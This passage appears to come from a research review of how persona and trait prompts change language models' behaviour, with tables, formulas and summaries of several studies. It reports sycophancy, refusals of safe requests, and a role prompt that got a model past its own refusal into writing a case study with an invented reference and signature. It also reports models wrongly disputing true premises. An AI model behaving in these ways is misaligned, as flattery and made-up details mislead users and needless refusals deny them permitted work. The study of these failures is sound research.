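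Eleven models were tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B. The table gives average correlations between their questionnaire answers and their behaviour. The last column shows how well each model's behaviour in one setting predicted its behaviour in the other.

| Task | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in the two settings |
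|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In the same conversation, the average for the first three tasks was 0.40, which is within the usual range for people. The Big Five reached no more than 0.07 on any of them. On stereotyping, however, a stronger stated intention to avoid bias was associated with more stereotyped answers. These results suggest that specific questions can predict what a model does, and that the earlier failures were partly due to using the Big Five.

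However, the success depended heavily on the shared conversation. In separate conversations, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across the tasks. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

Including a questionnaire in the conversation made the models less sycophantic. Without one, they gave in to the user in 55% of cases. The rate fell to 43% after questions about deferring when uncertain, and to almost zero after questions about independent judgement. Even the Big Five Inventory, which does not mention the task, reduced it to 17%. That inventory also raised the average number of cards turned over from 8.9 to 13.2. A researcher who gives a questionnaire and then tests behaviour in the same conversation is therefore not measuring the model's usual behaviour.

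The text of the questions may matter more than the model's answers to them. Kocielnik and colleagues compared matched runs under the two policies. The change in stated intention predicted the change in behaviour for risk-taking (0.46) but not for sycophancy (−0.02), although sycophantic behaviour changed a great deal. An experimenter could separate the two influences by leaving the questions in the conversation and removing or replacing the answers.

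They also tried 30 personas, such as "A former Olympic discus thrower", putting each description in the system prompt of both conversations. The personas made self-reports more repeatable. For openness, the correlation between a model's scores in the two settings rose from 0.01 to 0.61. But the link between answers and behaviour did not return in any of the nine models that had lost it, and it weakened in the other two.

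### What follows for a trait description that stays in the prompt

Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's answers and behaviour might agree. In common-cause coupling, a stable state that the model acquired in training shapes both. In context priming, the answers influence the behaviour because they are still in the conversation. Stereotyping fits the first explanation, since it hardly changed between conversations. Honesty partly fits the first explanation, and sycophancy fits the second.

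A trait description in the system prompt is a different case. It is not part of the model's training, but unlike a questionnaire in an earlier conversation, it is present whenever the model acts. A simple model helps to work out what each explanation predicts. Let t be the trait setting, s the self-report score and y the behaviour, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring random variation,

s = s₀ + a·t

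y = y₀ + b·t + c·s

Here s₀ and y₀ are starting values that depend on the model's training, a is the gain on the questionnaire, and b is the direct effect of the trait description on behaviour. The last term, c·s, applies only if the questionnaire is in the same conversation.

If a stable state is the only thing that shapes behaviour, b and c are both 0. Raising the setting can still change the self-report, because the prompt supplies the words for it, but the behaviour stays where training left it. If text in the context influences behaviour, c can be above 0, and so can b, because the trait description is also text in the context. The two explanations then make different predictions about behaviour:

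| Change to the test | If only a stable state shapes behaviour | If text in the context shapes behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the setting, with no questionnaire | No change | Moves towards the trait |
| Add a questionnaire before the task | No further change | May change again |
| Remove the trait description | No change | Returns to the model's default |
| Replace adjectives with a description of the action | No change | Probably a larger effect |

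If the second explanation is right, questionnaire answers and behaviour should correlate across settings even when they are measured in separate conversations, which removed the correlation for sycophancy. The same trait description would still influence both.

The equations also show how a test can exaggerate a setting's effect. Suppose a is 0.8, b is 0.1 and c is 0.5. In a fresh conversation, going from the lowest setting to the highest changes the behaviour by b, or 0.1. If the questionnaire comes first, the change is b + a·c, or 0.5. A developer who tests the agent this way would measure an effect five times as large as the one in use, where nobody gives the agent a questionnaire.

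Han and colleagues' results suggest that for agreeableness and sycophancy, a is large and b is close to 0, even though the persona prompt applied to both the questionnaire and the task. This seems to support the first explanation, but the questionnaires in the later study changed sycophancy a great deal, so this behaviour does respond to text in the context. The text probably has to be closely related to the behaviour. Questions about independent judgement mention changing an answer under pressure, which the word "cooperative" does not. The Big Five Inventory is evidence against this account, because it reduced sycophancy without mentioning the task. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so settling the question would require an experiment that tries both kinds of text on the same model.

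The 30 personas did not restore the correlation, but this is also weak evidence about a prompt such as "skepticism=5", because a persona such as a discus thrower doesn't imply a particular attitude to user pressure. To test that prompt, a developer has to count the agent's checks at different settings, in fresh conversations without a questionnaire. A questionnaire in a separate conversation is still a quick first test of the wording. If the score doesn't change between settings 1 and 5, the model may not have connected the text with the trait.

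## What persona prompts do to reasoning and task performance

Many researchers have given a model a persona and measured how well it does a task. Most of these personas are occupations, such as cardiologist or data scientist, so the results are only indirect evidence about a setting like scepticism 5. But they show whether a description of a person can change a model's procedure and conclusions as well as its tone.

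### Expert roles and factual questions

People often tell a model that it is an expert in the hope of getting better answers. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues tested this with 162 roles on factual questions. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), summarising the result in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, say that none of the roles reliably helped. Ji and colleagues add that the effects were small and hard to predict.

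*Bias Runs Deep* (2023) found that personas unrelated to a task can greatly reduce a model's performance on it. The study tested 19 personas on 24 reasoning datasets with four models, including GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of ChatGPT-3.5. In one comparison, the model scored 33% lower on average with a physically disabled persona than with an able-bodied one, because it made false assumptions about what a disabled person could do and so reached wrong conclusions.

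Hu and colleagues later found smaller losses from expert roles. They tested six open models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. A judge model scored open-ended tasks out of 10. Long expert personas raised the scores for extracting information by 0.65 and for science and engineering by 0.60, but lowered the score for coding by 0.65. Hu and colleagues attribute the science gain to a more structured format that suited the judge. If so, the gain was mostly a change of tone. A "Safety Monitor" persona also changed conclusions, raising the share of harmful requests that the models refused on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%.

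Two of the six models were reasoning models, trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 to reason at length before answering. Every persona raised these models' scores for reasoning, coding and science, and an expert in the relevant field did no better than a random persona. Hu and colleagues suggest that any long, structured text in the prompt triggers the reasoning these models learned in training. A developer who gave such a model a sceptical persona and saw better answers could wrongly credit the scepticism.

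### The same tasks with and without a role

Ji and colleagues made a more careful comparison in November 2026. They took real conversations in which a user had assigned the model a role and asked for substantial work, and rewrote each opening request in two versions that differed only in the role. One pair asked for code to predict sepsis and differed only in the phrase "as a data scientist". Both versions of each request contained the same one to three constraints that software can check, such as using no commas or writing exactly eight sentences.

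A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five turns. A judge model, Qwen3.5-397B, graded the answers with yes-or-no checklists. The researchers generated the checklists from the version without the role, so that an answer could not gain points just for sounding like a doctor. Each of the eight models produced about 2,680 conversations.

The table shows the change in score when the request named a role. Expert depth covers trade-offs, priorities and difficult cases, and procedural fidelity is whether a plan, checklist or piece of code is complete. Both use a scale from 1 to 5. The last two columns give the share of requests on which the model met every constraint.

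| Model | Expert depth | Procedural fidelity | Constraints met, no role | Constraints met, role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +0.99 | +0.69 | 76.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.92 | +0.63 | 80.3% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +0.98 | +0.63 | 80.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.96 | +0.80 | 84.5% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.39 | +0.51 | 78.4% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.01 | −0.24 | 74.9% | 58.0% |
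| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.53 | +0.19 | 89.4% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.05 | +0.19 | 89.0% | 58.9% |

The gains in depth depend heavily on the model. The four Qwen models gained nearly a full point, while the changes for Llama and Claude were too small to distinguish from zero. Where there was a gain, it could involve the substance of the advice as well as its tone. In the sepsis example, the answer without a role described a generic prediction method, while the answer with the role included a warning that giving a lot of fluid, the standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model's procedure changed.

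Instruction-following fell more consistently, with all eight models losing between 17 and 30 percentage points. Software checked the answers, so the result does not depend on a judge's preferences. The largest losses were on constraints that apply throughout the answer, such as word counts and forbidden words. Losses were smaller on titles and section labels.

One user asked for a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) to find mentions of a 13th-month salary in German, and banned commas from the response. Without a role, the model gave only the pattern. Given the role of "analyst", it added an introduction and usage notes that contained four commas. It mentioned the ban but applied it only to the pattern. An agent's system prompt often contains similar rules, so a developer who adds a persona should test whether the agent still follows them.

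A role can also change whether the model does the task at all. One model refused to write a detailed medical case study with references to photos. When given the role of "Medical Researcher", it wrote the case study, including an unsupported journal reference and a signature from a named doctor. Its depth score rose from 1 to 5, and its score for avoiding unsupported details fell from 5 to 2.6.

### Pairing and length

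Using the same task in both conditions matters because tasks differ so much. A regular expression and a clinical guideline would get different depth scores from almost any model. Suppose there are n tasks, the scores in each condition have standard deviation σ, and a task's two scores have correlation ρ. The variance of the average difference is then

2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

ρ is 0 when each condition uses different tasks. If ρ is 0.7, pairing removes 70% of the variance, so running 300 tasks in both conditions is as informative as running 1,000 different tasks in each. But the pairing is exact only for the opening request. After that, the simulated user responds to two different conversations, so later differences can build on earlier ones.

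Pairing does not solve the problem of length. Answers with a role were longer, and a longer answer has more room for trade-offs and difficult cases. Ji and colleagues therefore made two further comparisons on the Qwen models, whose answers grew the most. The first kept only pairs whose lengths were within about 20% of each other. The second used a regression, which can be written as

dᵢ = a + b · ln(Lᵢ / L′ᵢ) + error

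Here dᵢ is the difference in score on task i, and Lᵢ and L′ᵢ are the lengths of the answers with and without the role. When the lengths are equal, the logarithm is 0, so a is the gain that length does not account for.

| Qwen models | Full difference | Pairs of similar length | After regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.97 | +0.46 | +0.36 |
| Procedural fidelity | +0.69 | +0.23 | +0.21 |
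| Avoiding unsupported details | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.01 |

The gains in depth and procedural fidelity remain, but at about a third of their original size. The other two thirds are also real, since the role caused the extra length, and a user may be glad of the additional material. But a developer who wants only longer answers could ask for them directly, without a persona.

Answers written with a role contain slightly more unsupported details, such as statistics and citations with no basis in the conversation, but this difference disappears after accounting for length. Users still receive the longer answers, including any extra unsupported details. When a judge compared the two answers directly on this point, it preferred the one with the role in only 22% to 36% of cases across the six models with such comparisons. Ji and colleagues did not check whether these details were false, so the details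 are not proven errors.

With a role, the odds of meeting a constraint were 0.124 times the odds without a role. Adjusting for length barely changed that ratio, to 0.127, so length does not explain the loss in instruction-following.

The measured effect of a role also depends on which model grades the answers. Ji and colleagues had four models regrade 200 pairs of answers from Qwen3.5-397B. All four scored the answers with the role higher on procedural fidelity, by 0.49 to 0.63 points. On depth, the role raised scores by 0.35 points when Qwen graded its own answers, but by only 0.05 when Claude Opus 4.8 graded them. The judges' scores even conflicted on whether the role made the answers more or less factually correct, so the experiment is not good evidence that a role improves accuracy.

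### What a placebo prompt would add

Comparing a persona with no persona cannot separate the meaning of the text from the mere presence of more text. A placebo prompt can. It is about as long as the persona, sits in the same place and says nothing about how to behave. Let N be the average behaviour with no added text, P the average with the placebo and T the average with the trait text. Then

T − N = (P − N) + (T − P)

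The first bracket is the effect of adding any text, and the second is the effect of the trait text's content. Suppose an agent makes 2.0 searches per question with no added text, 2.6 with a placebo and 3.1 with a scepticism text. Without the placebo, we would attribute all 1.1 extra searches to scepticism, when only 0.5 came from the text's content.

The best placebo depends on the question being studied. *The Quine Test* (2026), a study of how well a written description can reproduce a model's behaviour, uses 529 words about ocean currents as a placebo. It also repeats the same prompt with new random seeds to show how much a model's answers vary by chance. Neutral prose like the ocean passage controls for length but not for the effect of telling the model that it is someone. The random personas used by Hu and colleagues do control for that effect, and for the reasoning models they accounted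 for nearly all of the gain. *Principled Personas* (2025) similarly compares the worst result from a set of irrelevant personas with the result with no persona.

Another person's profile is a less suitable placebo. *PsyAgent* (2026) replaced part of a personality prompt with mismatched content and kept the average length almost identical (513.9 tokens against 514.3). The difference in results remained, so it was not due only to a shorter prompt. But the mismatched text may have made results worse by contradicting the target personality. Using a description of a trusting person as the placebo for a scepticism text would have the same problem.

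Ji and colleagues did not test a neutral role, such as "as a colleague", as a placebo. Their role phrases were only a few words long, so prompt length is unlikely to matter much, but a neutral role would show whether the loss in instruction-following comes from asking for expertise or from naming any role at all.

### Expert roles judged on six measures

Whether an expert role helps can also depend on how a study combines its measures. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini, an older small model, answer 1,140 open-ended questions. The four conditions included no role, a generic expert in the field, and a more detailed role that software chose to suit the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six measures, without being shown which condition had produced it.

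| Measure | No role | Generic expert | Chosen role | Chosen role minus no role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 | −0.049 |
| Expertise depth | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 | +0.285 |
| Relevance | 4.749 | 4.728 | 4.780 | +0.031 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.626 | 4.809 | +0.116 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 | −0.346 |
| Correct for the current date | 3.952 | 3.957 | 3.911 | −0.041 |

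The six differences in the last column add up to −0.004, so with equal weights the role has almost no effect on the overall score. If depth counts double, answers with the role score 0.04 points higher, and if clarity counts double, they score 0.05 points lower. A study that reported only an average could therefore find that roles help, hurt or do nothing, depending on the weights, even though the answers changed noticeably.

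The effect also depended on the kind of question. The chosen role averaged slightly higher than no role on requests for advice, for example about chest pain on the stairs (4.403 versus 4.376), but lower on requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation (4.319 versus 4.435). Caution and professional detail are useful in advice about symptoms but can get in the way of an explanation.

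The role mostly changed the answers' tone and coverage. It made them longer, more technical and harder to read, but barely affected their accuracy. The extra length may account for part of the gain in depth, as it did for the Qwen models.

### A strategy game that removes tone

*Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025) tested personas in PERIL, a world-conquest game loosely based on Risk, where a model's wording earns no points. Before the game, the language model set priorities from 0 to 100 for rules such as attacking the player with the most regions, or attacking when it had at least twice as many units. In each turn, software scored the legal moves by these priorities and drew one at random, with better-scoring moves more likely. A persona could therefore affect the game only through these priorities.

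The researchers picked 50 short personas that differed widely in features such as strategic thinking, military expertise and willingness to take risks, as rated by GPT-4o mini. They then turned each persona into priorities in two ways:

- Direct: the model read the persona and the rules of the game, and set the numbers itself.
- Inventory: the model answered a questionnaire in character. One statement was "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions." Each answer was worth between −2 and +2 points. Software added the points to the priorities that fitted the statement and subtracted them from the opposite ones.

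For the inventory, r is a priority's points as a share of the maximum, from −1 to 1. If r is positive, the priority becomes 5 + 0.5 × 95 × r, so full agreement gives 52.5. If the points net to zero, the priority stays at its default of 5. Negative points barely lower it, because the formula for them has a minimum of 4.9.

Each tournament had 1,225 two-player games and gave every persona a skill rating. With GPT-4o and the inventory, the correlation between a persona's rated strategic thinking and its skill was 0.49 in one tournament and 0.40 in another. With the direct method, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.05. In the first inventory tournament, the persona of a geopolitical strategist ranked first and that of a young child laughing at a street performer ranked last. The contrast was broadly similar with Llama 4 Maverick, but the results were weaker and less consistent with Llama 3 8B.

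The result depended largely on the translation method. With the same model, game and personas, someone who tried only the direct method would have concluded that strategic personas do not play better. Licato and colleagues conclude that telling a model to act as a persona may change its style without changing its decisions much.

Another of their results complicates this. The skill rankings from the two direct tournaments correlated more strongly with each other (0.52) than those from the two inventory tournaments did (0.28). The direct priorities therefore produced lasting differences in play, but these had little to do with how strategic the persona was. They may not reflect the personas at all, because GPT-4o apparently generated its priorities only once. If both tournaments used the same numbers, even random ones would have produced fairly stable rankings.

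The inventory also has a built-in advantage because the researchers decided which priorities each statement would raise or lower, so a persona's answers were bound to affect related priorities together. It avoids the gap between questionnaire answers and behaviour because software turns the answers into behaviour.

A developer could likewise have software convert a scepticism setting of 4 into a minimum number of sources per claim. That would reliably control the agent's procedure, but it would not test the prompt's effect.

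### Risk and money

Winning at PERIL is an indirect measure of personality, because a reckless player can stay in character and still lose. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, measured risk-taking directly. They had Llama 3.3 70B choose among nine places to look for food. Places further out offered larger rewards but a higher risk of predator attack, which the model had to learn from experience. The persona texts stated an attitude to risk and an intention to seek or avoid it.

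| Persona | Average place chosen (1–9) | Average reward | Share of trials with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 3.11 | 7.70 | 14.5% |
| Neutral | 4.45 | 12.09 | 26.6% |
| Risk-seeking | 7.18 | 14.68 | 58.1% |

Without a persona, the average place was 4.26, close to the neutral persona. These are large changes in conclusion, and they concern the same behaviour that the text described. Han and colleagues' agreeableness prompts, whose wording was less closely related to the task, had much less effect on sycophancy.

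To describe the choices, Okada and colleagues fitted a formula that separates beliefs about danger from attitude to it. The value of place x is

Q(x) = V(x) · r(x)^θ − (1 − V(x)) · 10^θ

V(x) is the learned probability of being safe at x, r(x) = x² is the reward, 10 is the loss in an attack, and θ is the taste for risk, where 1 is neutral. The fitted values of θ were 0.33 for the risk-averse persona, 0.70 for the one labelled neutral and 1.40 for the risk-seeking one.

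Suppose the model has learned that place 3 is safe 85% of the time and place 7 is safe 50% of the time. At θ = 0.33, place 3 is worth 1.4 and place 7 only 0.7. At θ = 1.40, place 3 is worth about 15 and place 7 about 104. The best choice changes from place 3 to place 7 even though the evidence is the same. A risk setting can therefore legitimately change a decision without distorting any fact. Scepticism is less clear-cut because it concerns how much to believe.

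A study of investment decisions found similar results with more models. *FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models an investor profile and had them trade a simulated asset for 200 days. The profile was always in the system prompt. In one condition, the software also repeated the profile's core instruction, such as preserving capital, after each day's market data. A placebo condition instead repeated regulatory boilerplate of the same length. The researchers conclude that the instruction's content mattered, not just its late position in the prompt, but they ran the placebo on only some of the models.

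In a flat market, repeating the instruction raised the average share held in cash from 35.6% to 49.4%. In a bubble, it lowered the share of decisions that fitted the asset's true value from 85.9% to 78.4%, partly because cautious agents declined to buy when the asset was cheap. They traded worse by that measure, but they followed the instruction. A developer has to decide beforehand whether to judge agents by their accuracy or by how well they follow the trait, because otherwise a trait that works as intended will look like a loss of accuracy.

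When the instruction was repeated, Qwen2.5-7B seemed to return to language that suited the profile, but its trading got worse in all three kinds of market. Someone who read only its stated reasons would have wrongly concluded that the reminder had worked.

### Motivated reasoning

A persona can also give the model a conclusion to argue towards. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people judge evidence by whether it supports what they want to believe. This would change how the model reasons, and the change would be harmful because the answer would still look like a fair assessment.

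In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer had models summarise court decisions in roles such as judge, prosecutor and attorney, then examined which facts and parts of the legal reasoning each summary included. This is a better test than judging tone, because a summary can be neutral in tone and still leave out what hurts one side. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that a role and its goal can bias a model in a way that resembles motivated reasoning.

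Pate and colleagues themselves used no personas when they repeated four political studies with ten models, including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen3-8B. In one of the original studies, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position on an energy law. Across the four studies, no model's opinions closely followed the pattern of people's opinions. The highest rank correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, but the same model's correlation on another study was −0.26. Many results are missing because the models declined to give an opinion too often. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave too few answers in all four studies.

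A model without a persona has no party, so reminding it of party loyalty may have no effect. A persona gives the model that loyalty, so the two results are compatible. However, they don't establish how strong the effect is for personality traits.

A direct test for bias would have the model rate how convincing it finds two versions of a study with the same method and sample size but opposite results. One version finds that remote work raises productivity, and the other finds that it lowers it. If a model with a persona that favours remote work rates the first version at 80 and the second at 50, the study's result is affecting its ratings. With a persona that is merely strict, the model might rate both at 50. The difference between the two ratings measures bias, and their average measures strictness. A persona prompt could change either one.

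### Why a maths benchmark can miss a trait

Personality traits should have almost no effect on some tasks. A maths problem, for example, has one right answer that a cautious person and a bold one should both find. If a trait prompt leaves a model's maths score unchanged, it has not damaged the model's ability, but it could still change how the model advises, checks or decides when the evidence is mixed.

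Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a measure in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* that makes the size of this problem easier to see. They gave open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a persona statement and a choice between answers A and B. They then changed one attribute, such as the stated tolerance for risk, and measured how much the log odds of A changed. The log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of A.

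Suppose a persona lowers the log odds of A by 1 on every question:

| Probability of A before | Probability of A after |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 97% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 50% | 27% |

The persona pushes equally hard in each row. On a maths problem that the model almost always gets right, a benchmark would need thousands of answers to detect the change. If the model always gave its most likely answer, the top two rows would show no change. On a question where the top two answers are almost equally likely, the same push changes which one the model gives. A single accuracy score can also hide changes that a paired comparison of the answers would detect. If a persona turns 5% of answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, the score stays the same although a tenth of the answers have changed.

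Personas can change a model's answers much more on questions of judgement. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) gave a frontier model 1,500 personas and had it write out its reasoning and label content in a task about sensitive material. Agreement with human labels ranged from 0.416 for the worst persona to 0.792 for the best, where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of that gap is due to chance, since it compares the extremes of 1,500 results, but the personas clearly affected the labels as well as the reasoning text.

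*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) reports that personas changed both the tone of models' reasoning and their classifications on a hate-speech dataset. Models wrote simpler reasoning as a person with no formal education than as a university graduate. In one example, they also classified the same post differently depending on the persona, and the right-wing persona labelled it "Normal". Maths problems would have shown a change in tone at most.

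Even a clear effect on such questions may not carry over to another prompt or model. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompt, a pattern of persona effects fitted to the old wording predicted the new answers worse than one fitted to the new wording, in all six model pairs they tested. Patterns fitted to one model barely improved predictions for another. A developer therefore needs to retest a trait text after rewording it as well as after changing the model. If the setting makes no difference even on cases with mixed evidence, it probably does nothing.

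## Scepticism and literalism prompts

Hindsight's scepticism setting is supposed to make an agent both more cautious about claims and more attentive to the quality of evidence. An agent that catches more false claims at scepticism 5 than at 1 may have become better at telling false claims from true ones, or it may just doubt everything more. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with a test that contains only false claims.

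### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, can separate them. It models the agent as giving every claim a score for how false it looks and flagging those that score above a threshold. False claims score higher on average, but the scores overlap, so any threshold produces some mistakes. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average scores of false and true claims, in units of the scores' spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, and is negative when the threshold is below the midpoint. The lower the criterion, the more readily the agent flags claims.

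*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas. Let H be the hit rate (here, the share of false claims the agent flags) and F the false-alarm rate (the share of true claims it flags):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Suppose a developer tries a neutral and a sceptical prompt on the same claims:

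| Prompt | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Sceptical | 80% | 24% | 1.55 | −0.07 |

The sceptical prompt makes the agent doubt more claims without making it better at telling true from false. It catches more false claims, and the gap between the rates at which it flags false and true claims widens from 50 to 56 points, but d′ barely changes. If the prompt had improved the agent's judgement, the agent might have flagged 80% of the false claims and still only 10% of the true ones, for a d′ of 2.12.

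Which prompt scores higher depends on the share of claims that are false. When half the claims are false, the sceptical prompt is right 78% of the time and the neutral one 75%. When one claim in ten is false, the sceptical prompt is right 76% of the time and the neutral one 87%. In the extreme case, a model that always answers "no" gets every false item right, as *GeoContext* (2026) notes about location claims. A lower criterion for flagging claims can still be the right choice if a flag only triggers a quick check and a missed falsehood has serious consequences.

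The formulas assume that the scores of true and false claims are equally spread out. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* with three models and 168,000 trials. If the assumption holds, plotting z(H) against z(F) at different thresholds gives a line with a slope of 1, but the models' slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. With a slope of 0.6, a threshold change that raised false alarms from 10% to 24% would raise hits from 60% to only about 73%. The sceptical prompt's 80% would then be a real improvement, even though d′ hardly changes. Small differences in d′ are therefore weak evidence for or against a real improvement.

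### How system prompts affect refusals

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these formulas to refusals. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm, and tested eight kinds of system prompt on 13 models. The average criterion was 0.30 for prompts that put refusing first and 0.55 for prompts that put answering first. All 13 models had a lower criterion with the prompts that put refusing first.

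The prompts had much less effect on d′, which depended mainly on the model. Prompts that told the model to answer only when the evidence supports the answer, which resemble a scepticism setting, had an average d′ of 2.25, slightly below the 2.46 for prompts that put answering first. More detailed instructions did not help models discriminate either. The criterion fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.44 with explicit ones and 0.36 with explicit ones that included a default for doubtful cases, while d′ stayed close to 2.4.

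Refusing dangerous requests is only an analogy for doubting claims, and the three strongest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were each tested on just 28 to 30 requests. But the pattern also appears outside refusals. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that attempts to change models' response bias reliably moved the criterion in all 14 comparisons where it could move, but reliably moved d′ in only 3.

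### Questioning a premise

If a user asks in which year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe, a good answer corrects the premise. But a model that looks for false premises may also start correcting true ones. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested several models on four sets of questions to see whether they missed false premises or corrected true ones.

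The table shows results for Gemini 3 Flash on 100 questions about cancer with a false premise and 100 with true premises. A judge model, also Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5. Here a score of 4 or 5 on a false premise counts as a correction, and a score of 3 or below on a true one counts as wrongly questioning it. d′ and c are calculated from these counts, with a standard correction because z is undefined at 0%. Software produced two of the prompts by repeatedly rewriting the plain prompt to raise its score on practice questions.

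| Prompt | False premises corrected | True premises wrongly questioned | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to answer | 29% | 0% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Look for errors first, then answer | 54% | 27% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Rewritten using false premises only | 97% | 75% | 1.1 | −1.2 |
| Rewritten using both kinds | 50% | 3% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Decide whether a premise is false, then answer | 92% | 95% | −0.2 | −1.5 |

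The third prompt corrects almost all false premises but also disputes three-quarters of the true ones, so a test with only false premises would make it look best. The instruction to look for errors nearly doubled the corrections, but d′ fell, so the model became worse at telling true premises from false ones as well as more inclined to doubt. The prompt rewritten with both kinds of question did much better. It corrected far more false premises than the plain prompt while disputing few true ones. Its d′ is not clearly different from the plain prompt's, which is imprecise because it rests on zero false alarms.

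Wang and colleagues trace the problem to weak fact-checking. When they gave Gemini 3 Flash the premises of the cancer questions and asked whether each was true, it rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. With reasoning turned on, those figures were 98% and 22%. The models tended to reject whatever they could not prove. A level 5 text that forbids relying on unconfirmed claims is an instruction to do this, so it is risky for an agent with no good way to confirm anything.

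Web search sometimes helped. With the prompt rewritten on false premises, the model still corrected 91% of false premises when it could search, and the share of true premises it wrongly questioned fell from 75% to 33%. With the look-for-errors prompt, search barely changed that share, which went from 27% to 26%.

False premises are also rarer in ordinary use than in these tests. In a sample of 100 real chatbot questions, Wang and colleagues found that about 13% had one. If the table's average scores are weighted by that share, the plain prompt and the prompt rewritten with both kinds of question each score about 4.6 out of 5, the look-for-errors prompt scores 3.8, and the prompt rewritten on false premises only scores 2.9. This calculation counts both kinds of error as equally bad, which may be wrong for medical questions, where a false belief can be dangerous.

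Some models could be more sceptical. *RPCBench* (2026) tested eleven models on 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, identical except that one of each pair had a faulty premise. The models caught 49% of the faulty premises and wrongly criticised only 0.55% of the sound requests. With so few false alarms, a slightly lower threshold for questioning a premise could be worthwhile. For news questions, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro accepted false premises 20% of the time and GPT-5 64%. The models tended to accept the user's version of events and then search for material consistent with it. More searches would not fix that, because a sceptical agent also has to search for evidence against the premise.

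### Questioning users and documents

A system prompt can tell a model to doubt the user's claims. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tests two such prompts. The reflective one tells the model to "consider whether it is actually correct before agreeing" and to point out problems gently. The assertive one tells it to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and not to change its answer just because the user pushes back.

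The models answered multiple-choice questions that included a claim about the answer, either from the user or from a supposedly trustworthy source such as a textbook, a tool or an expert. On half the questions, accepting the claim would have corrected the model's initial wrong answer. The prompts mentioned only the user, but they also made the models less likely to accept claims from the trustworthy sources. The drops in acceptance for users and for sources had a correlation of 0.87 for four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, and 0.90 for two small open models.

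The models also differed in this way without any such prompt. Claude Opus 5 accepted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 78% and 98%. A test with only mistaken users would make Opus 5 look far more discerning than Sonnet 5, when it is mostly less likely to accept suggestions from either source.

On the two small models, the prompts also affected questions in which nobody made a claim:

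| Model and measure | No added prompt | Reflective | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, gave in to the user | 57.4% | 21.8% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on TriviaQA | 62.4% | 37.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on MMLU | 57.0% | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gave in to the user | 51.3% | 48.3% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on TriviaQA | 39.6% | 22.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on MMLU | 67.9% | 57.7% | 52.4% |

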